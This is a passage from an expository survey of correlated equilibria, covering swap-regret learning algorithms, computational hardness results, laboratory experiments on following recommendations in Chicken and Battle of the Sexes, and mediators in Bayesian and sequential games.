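2. Row finds a mixture that the proposals leave unchanged. If the "yield" learner proposes yielding with probability 0.9 and the "drive on" learner proposes it with probability 0.3, Row yields with probability 3/4, since 3/4 × 0.9 + 1/4 × 0.3 = 3/4.
3. Row plays this mixture, and each learner receives a share of the round's payoffs equal to the probability of its action. The "yield" learner's share is 3/4.

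Because the proposals leave the mixture unchanged, Row's payoff is the same as if Row had picked a learner at random and followed its proposal. The "yield" learner has low external regret on its share of the rounds, which limits what Row could have gained by replacing "yield" with any other action. Adding these limits over all the learners gives a bound on Row's swap regret.

Because the method splits its experience among N learners, it needs roughly N log N/ε² rounds, about N times as many as minimizing external regret takes. Blum and Mansour proved that a factor of about N is unavoidable if the learner must commit to one action in each round, and asked whether a learner that commits to a mixture could do better.

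Two groups independently answered yes in 2023: Dagan, Daskalakis and colleagues in *From External to Swap Regret 2.0*, and Peng and Rubinstein in *Fast swap regret minimization and applications to approximate correlated equilibria*. Their nearly identical algorithms stack d learners. The top learner rarely changes its mixture. Each learner below changes M times as often as the one above it, and restarts whenever that one changes. The player uses the average of all d mixtures.

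While one of these mixtures stays fixed, replacing its actions can earn no more than the best single action for that period, and the next learner down earns nearly that much. Swapping at one level therefore gains at most roughly the payoff of the level below minus the payoff of the level itself. When these gains are added down the stack, the intermediate payoffs cancel, and the bottom learner, which has no level below it, adds at most 1/d to the regret. If an ordinary learner reaches external regret ε in M rounds, the stack reaches swap regret ε + 1/d in M<sup>d</sup> rounds.

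For a fixed error, the number of rounds now grows only as a power of log N, but that power rises as the error shrinks. Ignoring constant factors, with 1,000 actions and a target error of 0.2, the stack's guarantee requires more than 10²² rounds, compared with about 170,000 for Blum and Mansour's method. The new algorithms help when the number of actions is extremely large and a rough answer is enough. Both groups also proved lower bounds. Dagan and colleagues showed that any learner needs either nearly N/ε² rounds or a number that is exponential in a power of 1/ε.

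Learning is slow when high accuracy matters. *Ellipsoid Against Hope*, a chapter of a 2026 tutorial, notes that typical learning algorithms need about 1/ε² rounds to reach an error of ε, so cutting the error by a factor of a thousand takes a million times as many rounds. The ellipsoid method's running time depends on log(1/ε), so the same improvement increases it only modestly, but one computer has to know every player's payoffs.

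### How many cells an approximate equilibrium needs

An advisor might prefer to draw from a short list of cells rather than from a distribution over a huge payoff table. In any two-player game with N actions per player, about log N/ε² cells are enough for an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium. If the advisor samples that many cells at random from an exact equilibrium, their frequencies in the sample will be accurate enough, because only 2N fixed deviations need checking. In a correlated equilibrium, each player hears the advice before choosing whether to deviate, and so has N<sup>N</sup> replacement rules to choose from. The same sampling argument would then require about N log N/ε² cells.

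Babichenko and co-authors showed in 2014 that about log²N/ε⁴ cells are enough for an approximate correlated equilibrium. Soleymani, Jaillet and colleagues (2026), in *Settling the Support Complexity of Correlated Equilibria*, proved that some games need that many. They used zero-sum games whose payoffs are randomly +1 or −1. If a distribution uses few cells, a player who hears the advice can almost certainly profit by switching to one of the many other random rows or columns.

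The number of cells required is the square of the number for a coarse equilibrium, so a correlated equilibrium may need about a million cells where a coarse one needs a thousand. In zero-sum games the players could do equally well without correlation. Each can randomise independently over log N/ε² actions, which already gives log²N/ε⁴ pairs.

The result also limits how fast players can learn. A record of k rounds contains at most k different cells, so players who pick single actions and use the record of play as evidence that they are near a correlated equilibrium need at least log²N/ε⁴ rounds in the worst case.

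### When an action is a whole plan

In poker, one "action" in the payoff table is a complete plan for every hand and every sequence of bets. The number of plans grows exponentially with the size of the game, so even one player's list is too long to write out. Papadimitriou and Roughgarden's method does not apply, and they expected such games to require radically different techniques.

The 2023 algorithms handle these games at any fixed level of accuracy, because the logarithm of the number of plans is manageable. Higher accuracy seems much harder to reach. In *Fixed Sets and the Hardness of Computing Correlated Equilibria*, Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues (2026) studied games in which each player picks a point in a high-dimensional space. They proved that finding a correlated equilibrium in these games is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium if the error must shrink as the game grows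 and the list of cells must stay polynomially long.

The proof uses a game of imitation. Player 1 wants to choose a point x close to Player 2's point y, and Player 2 wants y to be close to f(x), for a given function f. In a Nash equilibrium where neither player randomises, x = f(x), so the players have found a fixed point of f, and finding one is PPAD-complete. With an advisor, each recommended x need only be an average of values of f at other recommended points. Even so, the proof shows how to choose f so that any short list of such points reveals a fixed point of another function whose fixed points are hard to find.

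*Computing Normal-Form Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games is in PPAD* (Cheval, Horn and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for games in tree form such as poker, finding an exact correlated equilibrium over complete plans is no harder than the problems in PPAD, for any number of players. The algorithm first finds an approximate Nash equilibrium, then cuts the list of plan combinations to a manageable length without changing what anyone would gain by deviating. Finally, it uses a linear programme to find exact probabilities for the remaining combinations. The paper also proves that the task is PPAD-complete, even with two players, if the list must be about that short. An easy method that produces longer lists may still exist.

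Deciding whether such a game has a correlated equilibrium with social welfare above a given level is even harder. Florian Horn, one of the same researchers, proved in 2026 that this problem is EXPTIME-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm can solve it, whether or not P = NP.

Games are more tractable when every player can see the current situation. In a Markov game, play moves through a series of states, and the players' actions determine their payoffs and the probability of each next state. *Normal-Form Correlation in Markov Games* (Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a traffic coordinator who gives each vehicle a complete routing plan before it departs. Solving the last stage first and working backwards, the obvious way to compute such plans, can fail.

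In one example, Player 1 can stop and take 5/4, or continue to a Battle of the Sexes in which the players get 2 and 1 at one meeting place and 1 and 2 at the other. If a fair coin flip decides the place, continuing is worth 3/2 on average, so solving the game backwards leads Player 1 to continue. But Player 1 receives the whole plan before moving, and will stop and take 5/4 if the plan is to meet at the place where Player 1 gets only 1.

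The remedy is to use only correlated equilibria in which obeying is worth the same whatever advice a player hears. Player 1's plan then gives no reason to expect a lower payoff in later stages, so working backwards succeeds. An algorithm can find these equilibria approximately by trying many values for each player's payoff and solving a linear programme for each combination. For a fixed number of players, its running time is polynomial in the size of the game and in 1/ε, with a degree that grows with the number of players. If the advisor draws the advice for each state independently, the problem becomes PPAD-hard with many players, or with three players and exponentially small error.

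This extra condition can rule out useful correlated equilibria. In any correlated equilibrium of Chicken, obeying "yield" is worth at most 14/3, because otherwise the driver would rather drive on, and obeying "drive on" is worth at least 14/3. The two values can be equal only if the other driver yields with probability 2/3 in both cases, which is the mixed Nash equilibrium. An advisor who applied the method to a Markov game that ended in Chicken could therefore recommend only Nash equilibria for that stage. If the drivers' earlier actions could not affect whether they reached Chicken, the device that gives each of them 5¼ would still have worked.

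## Do people follow the advice?

The theory assumes that players follow advice if doing so is in their interest when the others follow it too. Since the 1990s, economists have tested this in laboratories, mostly with students who play for money. Subjects follow good advice more often than chance would predict, but far from always. In the most detailed test, their disobedience cancelled almost all the gain that private advice should have brought.

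### Coordinating by talking

In *An Experimental Study of Communication and Coordination in Noncooperative Games*, Moreno and Wooders (1998) let players correlate their choices themselves by exchanging messages. Three anonymous subjects, labelled Blue, Red and White, each chose a circle or a square. If all three chose the same figure, Blue and Red got $7.50 each; otherwise White got $15. Blue and Red therefore had to match each other without letting White guess their figure. Before playing once, the three exchanged typed messages for 15 minutes, and any two could write to each other privately.

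Blue and Red win half the time if they secretly pick one figure at random, compared with a quarter of the time in the mixed Nash equilibrium and never in the pure ones. In 69 plays, Blue and Red matched 59 times and won 31 times. Allowing for occasional mistakes, Moreno and Wooders could reject any mixture of Nash equilibria as an explanation, but not the correlated equilibrium. In the transcripts, the most common cause of a mismatch was a last-minute proposal to change the figure. In extra sessions, subjects played three times with different partners, and Blue and Red matched in 39 of the 40 second and third plays.

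Blue and Red had identical interests, so neither had a reason to betray the other. Chicken is a harder test because each driver wants the other to yield.

### Recommendations in Chicken

In *Recommended play and correlated equilibria*, Cason and Sharma (2007) had subjects play a game of Chicken that paid 39 each if both yielded and 3 each if neither did. If only one yielded, that player got 9 and the other got 48. A computer recommended that both yield with probability 1/4, and that only one yield with probability 3/8 for each player. Full obedience would have given each player 31⅛ on average, compared with 28½ if a coin toss had decided who yielded. Subjects obeyed about 80% of the time, and earned more than the mixed equilibrium predicts but less than full obedience would have given. This was a demanding test, because a player told to yield would have earned the same on average by disobeying,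 even if the other player always obeyed.

Subjects might also have obeyed only because they expected good payoffs from following the advice. To separate the two motives, Duffy and Feltovich compared four devices in *Correlated Equilibria, Good and Bad* (2010). In their game, each player earned 7 if both yielded and nothing if neither did. If only one yielded, that player earned 3 and the other earned 9. The 192 subjects played 40 rounds against changing opponents, with advice in 20 of them. The experimenters announced each device's probabilities and stressed that the advice was optional.

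| Advice | Correlated equilibrium? | Payoff if all obey | Obeyed, all rounds | Obeyed, last five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss between the lopsided outcomes | Yes | 6 | 67% | 70% |
| Equal thirds, no crash | Yes | 6⅓ | 73% | 76% |
| Crash 1/5, each lopsided outcome 2/5 | Yes | 4.8 | 54% | 53% |
| Both yield 4/5, each lopsided outcome 1/10 | No | 6.8 | 60% | 51% |

If subjects had ignored the advice and randomised as in the mixed equilibrium, their choices would have matched the advice by chance about 48% of the time for the device with crashes and 58% for the last device. Their actual choices did not match it much more often than that for either device.

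Subjects mostly disregarded the device with crashes, following 53% of its recommendations, even though it is a correlated equilibrium. Forges and Ray cite this experiment as showing that people follow about 75% of equilibrium recommendations and learn to ignore the others, but they wrongly give the 53% as the rate for non-equilibrium recommendations. Duffy and Feltovich conclude that advice works only if it is an equilibrium and also improves on what players could get without it.

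The last device in the table also tests deference to the experimenter. If the other driver obeyed, a driver told to yield could expect 8 by driving on and about 6.6 by yielding. Subjects followed this advice about 75% of the time at first, but only a little over half the time by the end. Some may have initially trusted the advice or wanted to please the experimenters, but these motives weakened when obeying cost them money.

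Higher obedience did not raise earnings much. Without advice, play was close to the mixed equilibrium, with a crash in 16% of meetings and an average payoff of 5.39. The equal-thirds device reduced crashes only to 14% and raised the average payoff to 5.44, far short of the promised 6⅓. The coin toss produced a slightly higher average of 5.65. None of the differences between devices was statistically significant, and the promised payoffs were so close that a difference would have been hard to detect. Still, the experiment provides no evidence that drivers earn more with private advice than with a coin toss they can both see.

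### Doubt about the other driver

Disobeying the advice can be sensible for someone who expects the other player to disobey. Cason and Sharma tested whether this explains disobedience by pairing subjects with robots that always followed the advice, and the subjects obeyed more often. They did so even when another person collected the robot's earnings, so feelings about that person's payoff could not explain the change. Cason and Sharma conclude that subjects paired with humans disobeyed mainly because they were unsure what the other player would do.

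*Following Recommendations from Public and Private Correlation Devices* (Bone, Drouvelis and colleagues, 2024) reports a more recent experiment that supports this conclusion. Its 96 subjects played 20 rounds of a Chicken game that paid 14 points each if both yielded, 17 and 11 if only one did, and 2 each for a crash. Half received recommendations from a coin toss between the two outcomes in which only one driver yields, and the other half from the private equal-thirds device. Both devices give each driver 14 points on average, and no correlated equilibrium gives the two drivers a higher average. Under the private device, a driver whose opponent obeys loses an average of 3 points by disobeying either recommendation, so Bone and colleagues expected subjects to obey both recommendations equally often.

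Subjects followed "yield" 75% of the time and "drive on" 65%, a difference significant only at the 10% level. With the coin toss, the rates were 88% and 69%. The difference the coin toss made is significant at the 5% level for "yield" but not for "drive on".

These rates look less puzzling if we calculate what obeying was worth against opponents who themselves obeyed only some of the time. Under the private device, obeying "drive on" pays only if the other driver obeys "yield" at least three times in four, and subjects did so 75.4% of the time. The same calculation for the other recommendations gives:

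| Advice heard | Gain from obeying if the other always obeys | Gain from obeying, given what others did | Obeyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private device, "drive on" | 3 | 0.05 | 65% |
| Coin toss, "drive on" | 3 | 1.5 | 69% |
| Private device, "yield" | 3 | 2.4 | 75% |
| Coin toss, "yield" | 9 | 5.3 | 88% |

People obeyed more often when obeying was actually worth more. This pattern rests on only four averages, but it suggests that subjects responded to incentives, including the risk created by each other's disobedience. Bone and colleagues add two other possible reasons. Yielding looks like the safe choice, since it earns at most 3 points less than driving on and avoids any risk of a crash. Some subjects may also have been trying to reach the outcome where both yield.

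### Unequal payoffs

Advice can be fair on average and still leave one player much worse off than the other each time. Anbarcı, Feltovich and Gürdal (2018) studied this in *Payoff inequity reduces the effectiveness of correlated–equilibrium recommendations*, with 288 subjects in Istanbul and six versions of the Battle of the Sexes. Two players each choose A or B and get nothing if they choose the same letter. If they choose different letters, the player who chose A gets the larger payoff. The computer advised one player to choose A and the other to choose B, with a fair coin toss deciding who got which advice.

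| Payoffs for A and B | Obeyed "choose A" | Obeyed "choose B" |
|---|---|---|
| 10 and 7 | 92% | 84% |
| 13 and 7 | 87% | 79% |
| 10 and 4 | 94% | 67% |
| 7 and 1 | 91% | 58% |
| 10 and 1 | 87% | 47% |
| 13 and 1 | 92% | 41% |

If players cared only about their own expected payoffs and trusted each other to obey, they would follow both recommendations in all six games. Anbarcı and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which people dislike being behind. A player advised to choose B values the outcome at their own payoff minus α for every point by which the other player is ahead. If the payoffs are 13 and 1, the player who gets 1 would rather both got nothing whenever α is above 1/12.

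A selfish player might disobey for a different reason. Someone advised to choose B for 1 point can choose A instead and hope that the other player disobeys advice to choose A. With payoffs of 13 and 1, this gamble earns more on average than obeying if more than one in fourteen players told to choose A disobey, and about one in twelve did. The gamble also earned more on average in the game with payoffs of 10 and 1.

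Another part of the experiment gives better evidence for the fairness explanation. One player in each pair could decide whether both would receive advice. In the game with payoffs of 10 and 1, 98% of those then advised to choose A did so. Disobeying "choose B" therefore lowered a player's payoff by about 0.8 points on average, but half the subjects still disobeyed. They may have disliked the unequal split or misjudged the other player. The model also predicts that people will request advice less often in the more unequal games, but they requested it 78% of the time overall, with no systematic difference between games.

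### Plain words and codes

In theory, the wording of a signal makes no difference as long as the players know what each signal stands for. *Coordination via correlation* (Duffy, Lai and Lim, 2016) tested this in a Battle of the Sexes game with payoffs of 9 and 3. In one version, the computer sent both players the same message, either "X" or "Y", which were the names of the two actions. In another, it sent them both "@" or both "#", which had no agreed meaning. Each message was equally likely.

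Subjects coordinated better with the plain messages, especially when they met a new partner each round. With the symbols, they first had to work out what each one meant, and different groups settled on different meanings. Groups that found a shared meaning for the plain messages always took "X" to mean X. Plain advice therefore also provides a focal point, a choice that stands out so clearly that each player expects the other to make it. But a focal point is not enough to keep people following advice, since Duffy and Feltovich's subjects learned to ignore equally plain advice when following it wasn't profitable.

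When the same two people played together throughout, they often ignored the device and took turns getting the 9. Taking turns gives each player 6 on average, the same as following the advice, and they only need to remember the previous round.

### Accepting advice in advance

Forges and Ray also describe a test of coarse correlated equilibrium by Georgalos, Ray and Sen Gupta (2020). The experimenters used games similar to Moulin and Vial's three-by-three game, in which accepting the device pays 4 on average and the only Nash equilibrium pays 3. Fewer than 10% of pairs accepted the device, but about 70% of subjects accepted the same payoffs when offered them as a simple lottery.

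The first figure is for pairs and the second is for individuals, which exaggerates the contrast. If 70% of individuals had accepted the device independently, about 49% of pairs would have accepted it, still far above 10%. Dislike of the device's odds was therefore not the only reason subjects rejected it, although Forges and Ray suggest that some people may have been put off because it gives a player the top prize in only one of three outcomes.

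The lottery's payoff doesn't depend on anyone else, but the device is worth accepting only if the other player accepts too. In Moulin and Vial's game, if Row accepts while Column opts out and plays left, the Nash action, Row averages 1⅔. Row would have got 3 by opting out and playing top, so opting out is the best reply to a player who opts out. Of the subjects who declined the device, 77% went on to play the Nash equilibrium.

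### Playing without an advisor

Theories of regret-based learning predict that players who respond to past play will approach the set of correlated equilibria without any advice. In Duffy and Feltovich's rounds without advice, opponents changed from round to round, and the two players' choices were almost always statistically independent. But play leaned towards one of the lopsided equilibria in nine of the sixteen sessions. This was possible because one group always played as Row and the other as Column.

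Friedman, Rabanal and colleagues (2021) used Chicken and one other game, with no device, to test whether the average frequencies of play look like independent randomising and, if not, whether they are close to a fair and efficient correlated equilibrium. According to *(Re-) Inventing the Traffic Light* (Anufriev, Duffy and colleagues, 2024), the study found that people may learn to correlate their choices without a device. In an experiment by Cason, Sharma and Vadovič, subjects who predicted the outcomes of other people's games tended to expect correlated play, even though those players had no device.

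### People as advisors

Anufriev and colleagues had subjects act as the advisor. Each subject chose the probabilities with which a device recommended actions to two robot players that followed a recommendation only if doing so gave them the highest expected payoff. The subject earned money only if the robots followed every recommendation, and earned more when the worse-off robot had a higher expected payoff. Subjects had five attempts at each game.

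Within those attempts, 79% of subjects found the best device for the Battle of the Sexes and 73% for Matching Pennies, but only 18% and 30% did for two versions of Chicken. At least 93% found some device that the robots would obey in each version of Chicken. On their final attempts, subjects tended to recommend mutual yielding less often than the robots would have accepted. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, only 37% found the best device, which always recommends informing. Many still recommended cooperation on their last attempt, although the robots would never follow that advice.

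## What kinds of advice are possible when players have private information or move in turn?

So far, most players have known one another's payoffs and acted at the same time. Real drivers may not know whether the oncoming car is taking someone to hospital, and one of them may act first. What an advisor can achieve then depends on what the advisor knows about each player and when each player hears the advice.

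### Games with private information

In a Bayesian game, each player has private information, called a type. A driver's type might be how urgent the journey is, and a bidder's type might be an estimate of what an oil field is worth. The economist John Harsanyi developed these games in the 1960s. *Playing Bayesian games better with separable quantum states than with any classical correlation* (Wang, Scarpa and Winter, 2026) defines one by listing the players, their possible types and actions, a probability for each combination of types, and each player's payoff for every combination of types and actions. Everyone knows these probabilities, called the common prior, but each player learns only their own type before acting. A strategy names an action for each type the player might have.

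The game below comes from Milchtaich (2025), in *Quantum Advantage in Bayesian Games*. Row and Column each have type A or type B, and the four combinations are equally likely. The two players always receive the same payoff:

| | Same type, Column plays +1 | Same type, Column plays −1 | Different types, Column plays +1 | Different types, Column plays −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Row plays +1** | 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
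| **Row plays −1** | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Players of the same type earn 2 by matching, and players of different types earn 3 only if both play +1. They would do best by always playing +1, which earns 2½ on average and needs no advisor. The game is useful because it has another, less profitable pattern of play that only some kinds of advisor can sustain.

### Why one concept becomes several

In a game without types, an advisor only needs to tell each player one action, and withholding everything else never hurts. In a Bayesian game, the right action may depend on the player's type. An advisor who doesn't know the type has to give the player a plan, such as "play −1 if you are type A and +1 if you are type B". The player then also learns what the advice would have been for the other type, which may give them a reason to disobey.

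Aumann's single concept therefore splits into several. Forges (1993), in *Five Legitimate Definitions of Correlated Equilibrium in Games with Incomplete Information*, surveyed four definitions from the literature, showed that they are not equivalent, and added an approach based on players' beliefs about each other's beliefs. The main kinds of advisor are:

| Advisor | What the advice can depend on | What each player hears | What must be optimal |
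|---|---|---|---|
| Type-unaware device | Chance only | A plan covering all their types | Following the plan |
| Device with a signal for each type | Chance and the receiver's own type | An action for their actual type | Obeying |
| Belief-invariant mediator | Chance and all reported types | An action that reveals nothing about the others' types | Reporting honestly and obeying |
| Unrestricted mediator | Chance and all reported types | An action | Reporting honestly and obeying |
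| Omniscient mediator | Chance, all true types and perhaps more | An action | Obeying |

Milchtaich (2014) distinguishes 14 or 15 classes of correlated equilibrium outcomes in *Implementability of Correlated and Communication Equilibrium Outcomes in Incomplete Information Games*. Wang and colleagues count eleven notions of equilibrium when they include quantum devices. All eleven coincide with Aumann's concept when each player has only one type.

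Signals can depend on players' types even if no one spies on the players. Milchtaich mentions firms that all see the same public data about an asset for sale. Experienced firms can learn more from that data. Signals can also give information about other players' types. For example, a farmer can use recent weather to estimate how much other farmers have to sell.

### Two coins

Suppose someone tosses two fair coins, A and B. Each player sees only the coin that matches their type and plays +1 on heads and −1 on tails. Players of the same type see the same coin, so they always match. Players of different types see different coins, so both play +1 a quarter of the time. Each player's average payoff is therefore ½ × 2 + ½ × ¼ × 3 = 1.375.

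Obeying is optimal. Suppose Row has type A and sees tails. If Column also has type A, Column has seen the same tails and will play −1. If Column has type B, Column will play +1 half the time. Row then expects:

- from playing −1, ½ × 2 = 1;
- from playing +1, ½ × ½ × 3 = ¾.

After heads, playing +1 earns 1¾ on average and playing −1 earns nothing.

If every player sees both coins, following the same rule would still produce the same actions, but the rule is no longer an equilibrium because one player sometimes gains by breaking it. Suppose Row has type A, coin A shows tails and coin B shows heads. Playing −1 still earns 1. But Row now knows that a type-B Column will play +1, so playing +1 earns ½ × 3 = 1½.

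Milchtaich shows that no other type-unaware device can produce this pattern of play in equilibrium. Players of the same type always match, so whenever Row receives a plan, Column must receive the same one. If the plan gives the two types different actions, the type that should play −1 earns 1 by obeying and 1½ by switching, as above, so the plan must give both types the same action. But then players of different types would always match too, whereas in the two-coin pattern they differ half the time.

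The incentive conditions show where the extra information does its damage. Let p(s, t) be the prior probability that Row has type s and Column has type t, and let m(f, g) be the probability that the device draws plan f for Row and plan g for Column. Write u(r, c; s, t) for Row's payoff. If Row has type s and hears the whole plan f, following it is optimal when

Σ p(s, t) × m(f, g) × [u(f(s), g(t); s, t) − u(r′, g(t); s, t)] ≥ 0, summing over Column's types t and plans g,

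for every alternative action r′. There is one such condition for each plan. A player who hears only the action r for their actual type faces a single condition for r, which is the sum of these conditions over all plans f with f(s) = r. In the two-coin game, a type-A player who sees only tails on coin A averages over the two possible results of coin B. Disobeying gains ½ if coin B shows heads and loses 1 if it shows tails, so on average it loses ¼.

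### Choosing an envelope

The device has to stop players from seeing a coin meant for another type. Milchtaich imagines sealed envelopes, each marked with a type, and lets each player open only one. Opening the envelope marked B amounts to reporting type B, so players need a reason to open the one that matches their true type.

In the two-coin game, players have a reason to report their types honestly. Suppose Row has type A but opens envelope B. If it shows heads, a type-B Column will certainly play +1 and a type-A Column will do so half the time, so Row's best choice is +1, with an expected payoff of ½ × 3 + ½ × ½ × 2 = 2. If it shows tails, either action has an expected payoff of ½. Misreporting therefore averages 1.25, compared with 1.375 for honest play.

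Other payoffs can give players a reason to open the envelope meant for the other type. In another of Milchtaich's games, players earn 1 if they match and −1 if they don't, except that both earn 0 if both are type A. With the same two coins, a type-A player averages 0, because coin A gives no information about what a type-B player will do. Opening envelope B instead would guarantee a match with any type-B player and earn ½ on average. The two-coin device therefore still works if each player can see only the coin for their own type, but not if players can choose which coin to see.

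### Advice that reveals nothing about the others

A mediator who knows both players' types can link their actions more tightly than any pair of coins, even without telling either player anything about the other's type. Milchtaich gives this pattern for players who choose left or right:

- If both have type A, they choose the same side.
- Otherwise, they choose opposite sides.
- Each player chooses left half the time, whatever the two types are.

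The mediator tosses a coin to pick Row's side, then gives Column the same side or the opposite one, depending on the types. Because "left" is equally likely in every case, Row learns nothing from it about Column's type. Advice with this property is belief-invariant, or no-signalling. If Q(r, c | s, t) is the probability that the mediator recommends r and c when the types are s and t, the requirement for Row is that

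Σ Q(r, c | s, t), summing over Column's actions c,

does not depend on t. The same must hold for Column with the roles reversed.

No device that gives each type its own signal can produce this pattern. Each draw of signals would have to fix what each player does as either type. Suppose type-A Row goes left. Type-A Column must then go left, type-B Column must go right, and type-B Row must also go right, to be opposite type-A Column. But then both type-B players go right when they should be on opposite sides. Starting with type-A Row on the right leads to the same contradiction, so each draw can meet the requirement for at most three of the four combinations of types. Milchtaich uses the example to correct the economist Kevin Cotter, who proposed in 1994 that type-by-type signals can produce exactly the outcomes that satisfy belief invariance.

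Wang and colleagues call a pattern of actions given types a behaviour. A behaviour is local if players can reproduce it using shared randomness that is independent of their types. Every local behaviour is belief-invariant, but the pattern above shows that the converse is false. The two-coin behaviour is local because players who saw both coins could carry it out, although they wouldn't want to.

### A mediator who has to ask

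In a communication equilibrium, a mediator first collects reports of the players' types and then sends advice, and each player does best to be honest and obedient if the others are. Chicken shows why honesty needs a condition of its own. Suppose each driver is on an urgent journey with probability 1/2, independently of the other. The mediator wants to let an urgent driver go first when the other is not urgent, and to toss a coin otherwise. Drivers will obey, because every recommendation sends exactly one of them through. But consider a driver with no urgent business and the usual payoffs of 7 for driving on and 2 for yielding:

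- An honest report leads to a coin toss if the other is not urgent and to yielding if the other is urgent, for an average of ½ × 4½ + ½ × 2 = 3¼.
- A claim of urgency leads to driving on if the other is not urgent and to a coin toss if the other is urgent, for an average of ½ × 7 + ½ × 4½ = 5¾.

Everyone would claim to be in a hurry, so a mediator can run this scheme only if it can see who really is, rather than having to ask.

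The formal condition has to cover players who lie and then also disobey. If Row has type s, then for every report s′ and every rule f that replaces each recommendation r with an action f(r), honest and obedient play must be at least as good:

Σ p(s, t) × [Σ Q(r, c | s, t) × u(r, c; s, t) − Σ Q(r, c | s′, t) × u(f(r), c; s, t)] ≥ 0,

where the outer sum runs over Column's types t and the inner sums run over r and c. Setting s′ = s leaves only the obedience constraints. As with plain recommendations in a game without types, a revelation principle ensures that richer messages would add nothing. Players only need to report types, and the mediator only needs to recommend actions.

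A mediator can sometimes deter lies by responding badly to reports that don't fit together. Milchtaich takes an example from Gerardi in which Players 1 and 2 are each ordinary or special, but never both special. The other three combinations are equally likely. Only Player 3 acts, by choosing one of four options:

| True types | Option A | Option B | Option C | Option D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both ordinary | −1, −1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0, −1 | 0, 0, −1 |
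| Only Player 2 special | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 | −3, 0, 1 | 1, 0, −1 |
| Only Player 1 special | 0, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 1, −1 | 0, −3, 1 |

The mediator recommends A if Players 1 and 2 both report being ordinary and B if exactly one reports being special, which always gives Player 3 the highest payoff of 1. An ordinary Player 1 who reports honestly gets −1 or 1 with equal probability, depending on Player 2's type, averaging 0. If Player 1 instead claims to be special, he gets 1 when Player 2 is ordinary. When Player 2 really is special, the mediator receives two claims that cannot both be true and cannot tell who lied.

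The mediator then has to choose between C and D. Under C, a lying Player 1 loses 3 points and a lying Player 2 gains 1. Under D, these payoffs are reversed. If the mediator always chose C, Player 2 could lie safely and average 1. The mediator therefore has to choose C and D with equal probability. A liar then loses an average of 1 point when the claims conflict, which exactly cancels the gain of 1 from a lie that succeeds.

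This mediator helps Player 3 but hurts the other two. With no information, Player 3 would always choose B, averaging 2/3, and the other two would always get 1. Under the mediator, Player 3's average rises to 1, but the others' averages fall to 1/3 each. The other two would rather not be asked, although neither gains by being the only one to lie.

### An advisor who knows everything

An omniscient mediator needs no reports, so only obedience matters. If Row has type s and hears r, the condition is

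Σ p(s, t) × Q(r, c | s, t) × [u(r, c; s, t) − u(r′, c; s, t)] ≥ 0, summing over Column's types t and actions c,

for every alternative r′. Forges called the resulting outcomes Bayesian solutions. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris pointed out that the mediator might also know things that no player's type reveals, such as how much oil a field really holds. They called this more general version Bayes correlated equilibrium. Its obedience constraints also sum over the unknown facts.

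Such a mediator could hardly exist, but Forges and Ray explain that it can be a metaphor for whatever the players might know. Suppose a researcher watches firms bid for an oil field but can't tell which of them have commissioned surveys or heard rumours. The Bayes correlated equilibria are all the outcomes that could arise in a Nash equilibrium under some assumption about that extra information. The researcher can therefore work out which outcomes are possible without knowing what each firm knows.

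The definitions also differ on which outcomes rational play can produce, a question Aumann's 1987 theorem settles for games without types. Forges's 1993 article proves that his result extends to the version with a separate signal for each type, which treats every type of every player as a separate player. A mistake in that article led her to re-examine the definitions, in *Correlated Equilibrium in Games with Incomplete Information Revisited* (Forges, 2006). Milchtaich considers the Bayesian solution the full extension of Aumann's idea, since nothing in that idea stops a player from having evidence about another's type. This seems the better reading if the aim is to allow for any information that rational players might have. The narrower definitions are more useful for designing an actual device, because they specify what information the device needs.

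Each step from a type-unaware device to envelopes, and then to a belief-invariant mediator, an unrestricted mediator and an omniscient one, keeps every existing equilibrium outcome. Milchtaich proves that each step also adds new outcomes in some games, even when the two players have identical interests. The same is true of the payoffs players can reach.

### When players move in turn

A Bayesian game can be seen as a game in stages, in which chance first assigns the players' types and the players then act. In longer games, players also learn as they play, and an advisor can choose when to give advice.

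Forges and Ray present an example by the economist Roger Myerson. Player 1 first chooses "out", which ends the game with 3 for each player, or "in". After "in", both players choose at the same time:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 0 | 2, 7 |
| **Bottom** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

Suppose both players see a fair coin toss after Player 1 has gone in. On heads they play top and right, and on tails they play bottom and left. As with the coin toss in Chicken, neither player wants to deviate after seeing the result. Before the toss, Player 1 expects ½ × 2 + ½ × 7 = 4½ from going in, which is better than 3. Player 2 also averages 4½.

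Advice given before the game cannot achieve this. If Player 1 learned at the start that the plan was "in, then top", going in would earn at most 2, so Player 1 would stay out and take 3. Player 1 therefore goes in only to play bottom. Player 2 can work this out and does best to play left, which earns 2. So Player 2 cannot average more than 3 in any equilibrium based on such advice.

The later coin toss doesn't increase the total. If Player 1 goes in and plays bottom while Player 2 plays left, their payoffs also sum to 9, but Player 1 gets 7. The delay allows an even split on average, because Player 1 has to commit to going in before knowing who will get the 7.

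Forges and Ray use the term "autonomous device" for a source that sends signals at each stage without learning anything about the play. It can recommend a rule for the coming stage that specifies what a player should do after every history they might have seen. Like the plans of a type-unaware device, such a rule can give a player too much information.

### Advice that arrives only when needed

Von Stengel and Forges (2008), in *Extensive-form correlated equilibrium*, define a device that tells players less in advance. In an extensive-form game (a game drawn as a tree of moves), an information set is a group of positions that the player to move cannot tell apart. Before the game starts, the device draws a recommended move for every information set, but a player hears each recommendation only on reaching that information set. The probability distribution the device draws from is an extensive-form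 correlated equilibrium if no player gains by departing from the recommendations while the others follow them.

In Myerson's game, the device could toss its coin before play begins and keep the result secret. It first tells Player 1 only "in". If Player 1 goes in, the device then tells Player 1 "top" and Player 2 "right", or Player 1 "bottom" and Player 2 "left", depending on the result. Both players again average 4½. The timing of the toss therefore doesn't matter, as long as the players learn the result only after Player 1 has gone in.

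Recommending moves one at a time also makes the equilibria easier to describe than correlated equilibria over complete plans. Von Stengel and Forges show that a polynomial number of constraints describes all the extensive-form correlated equilibria in two-player games without chance moves, where players remember everything they knew and did. Poker falls outside this result because chance deals the cards.

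Forges and Ray say that the concept still lacks firm foundations, despite its good computational properties. One practical difficulty is that the players send no reports, so something has to ensure that a player receives each recommendation only on reaching the information set it applies to, just as something had to keep players from opening the wrong envelope.

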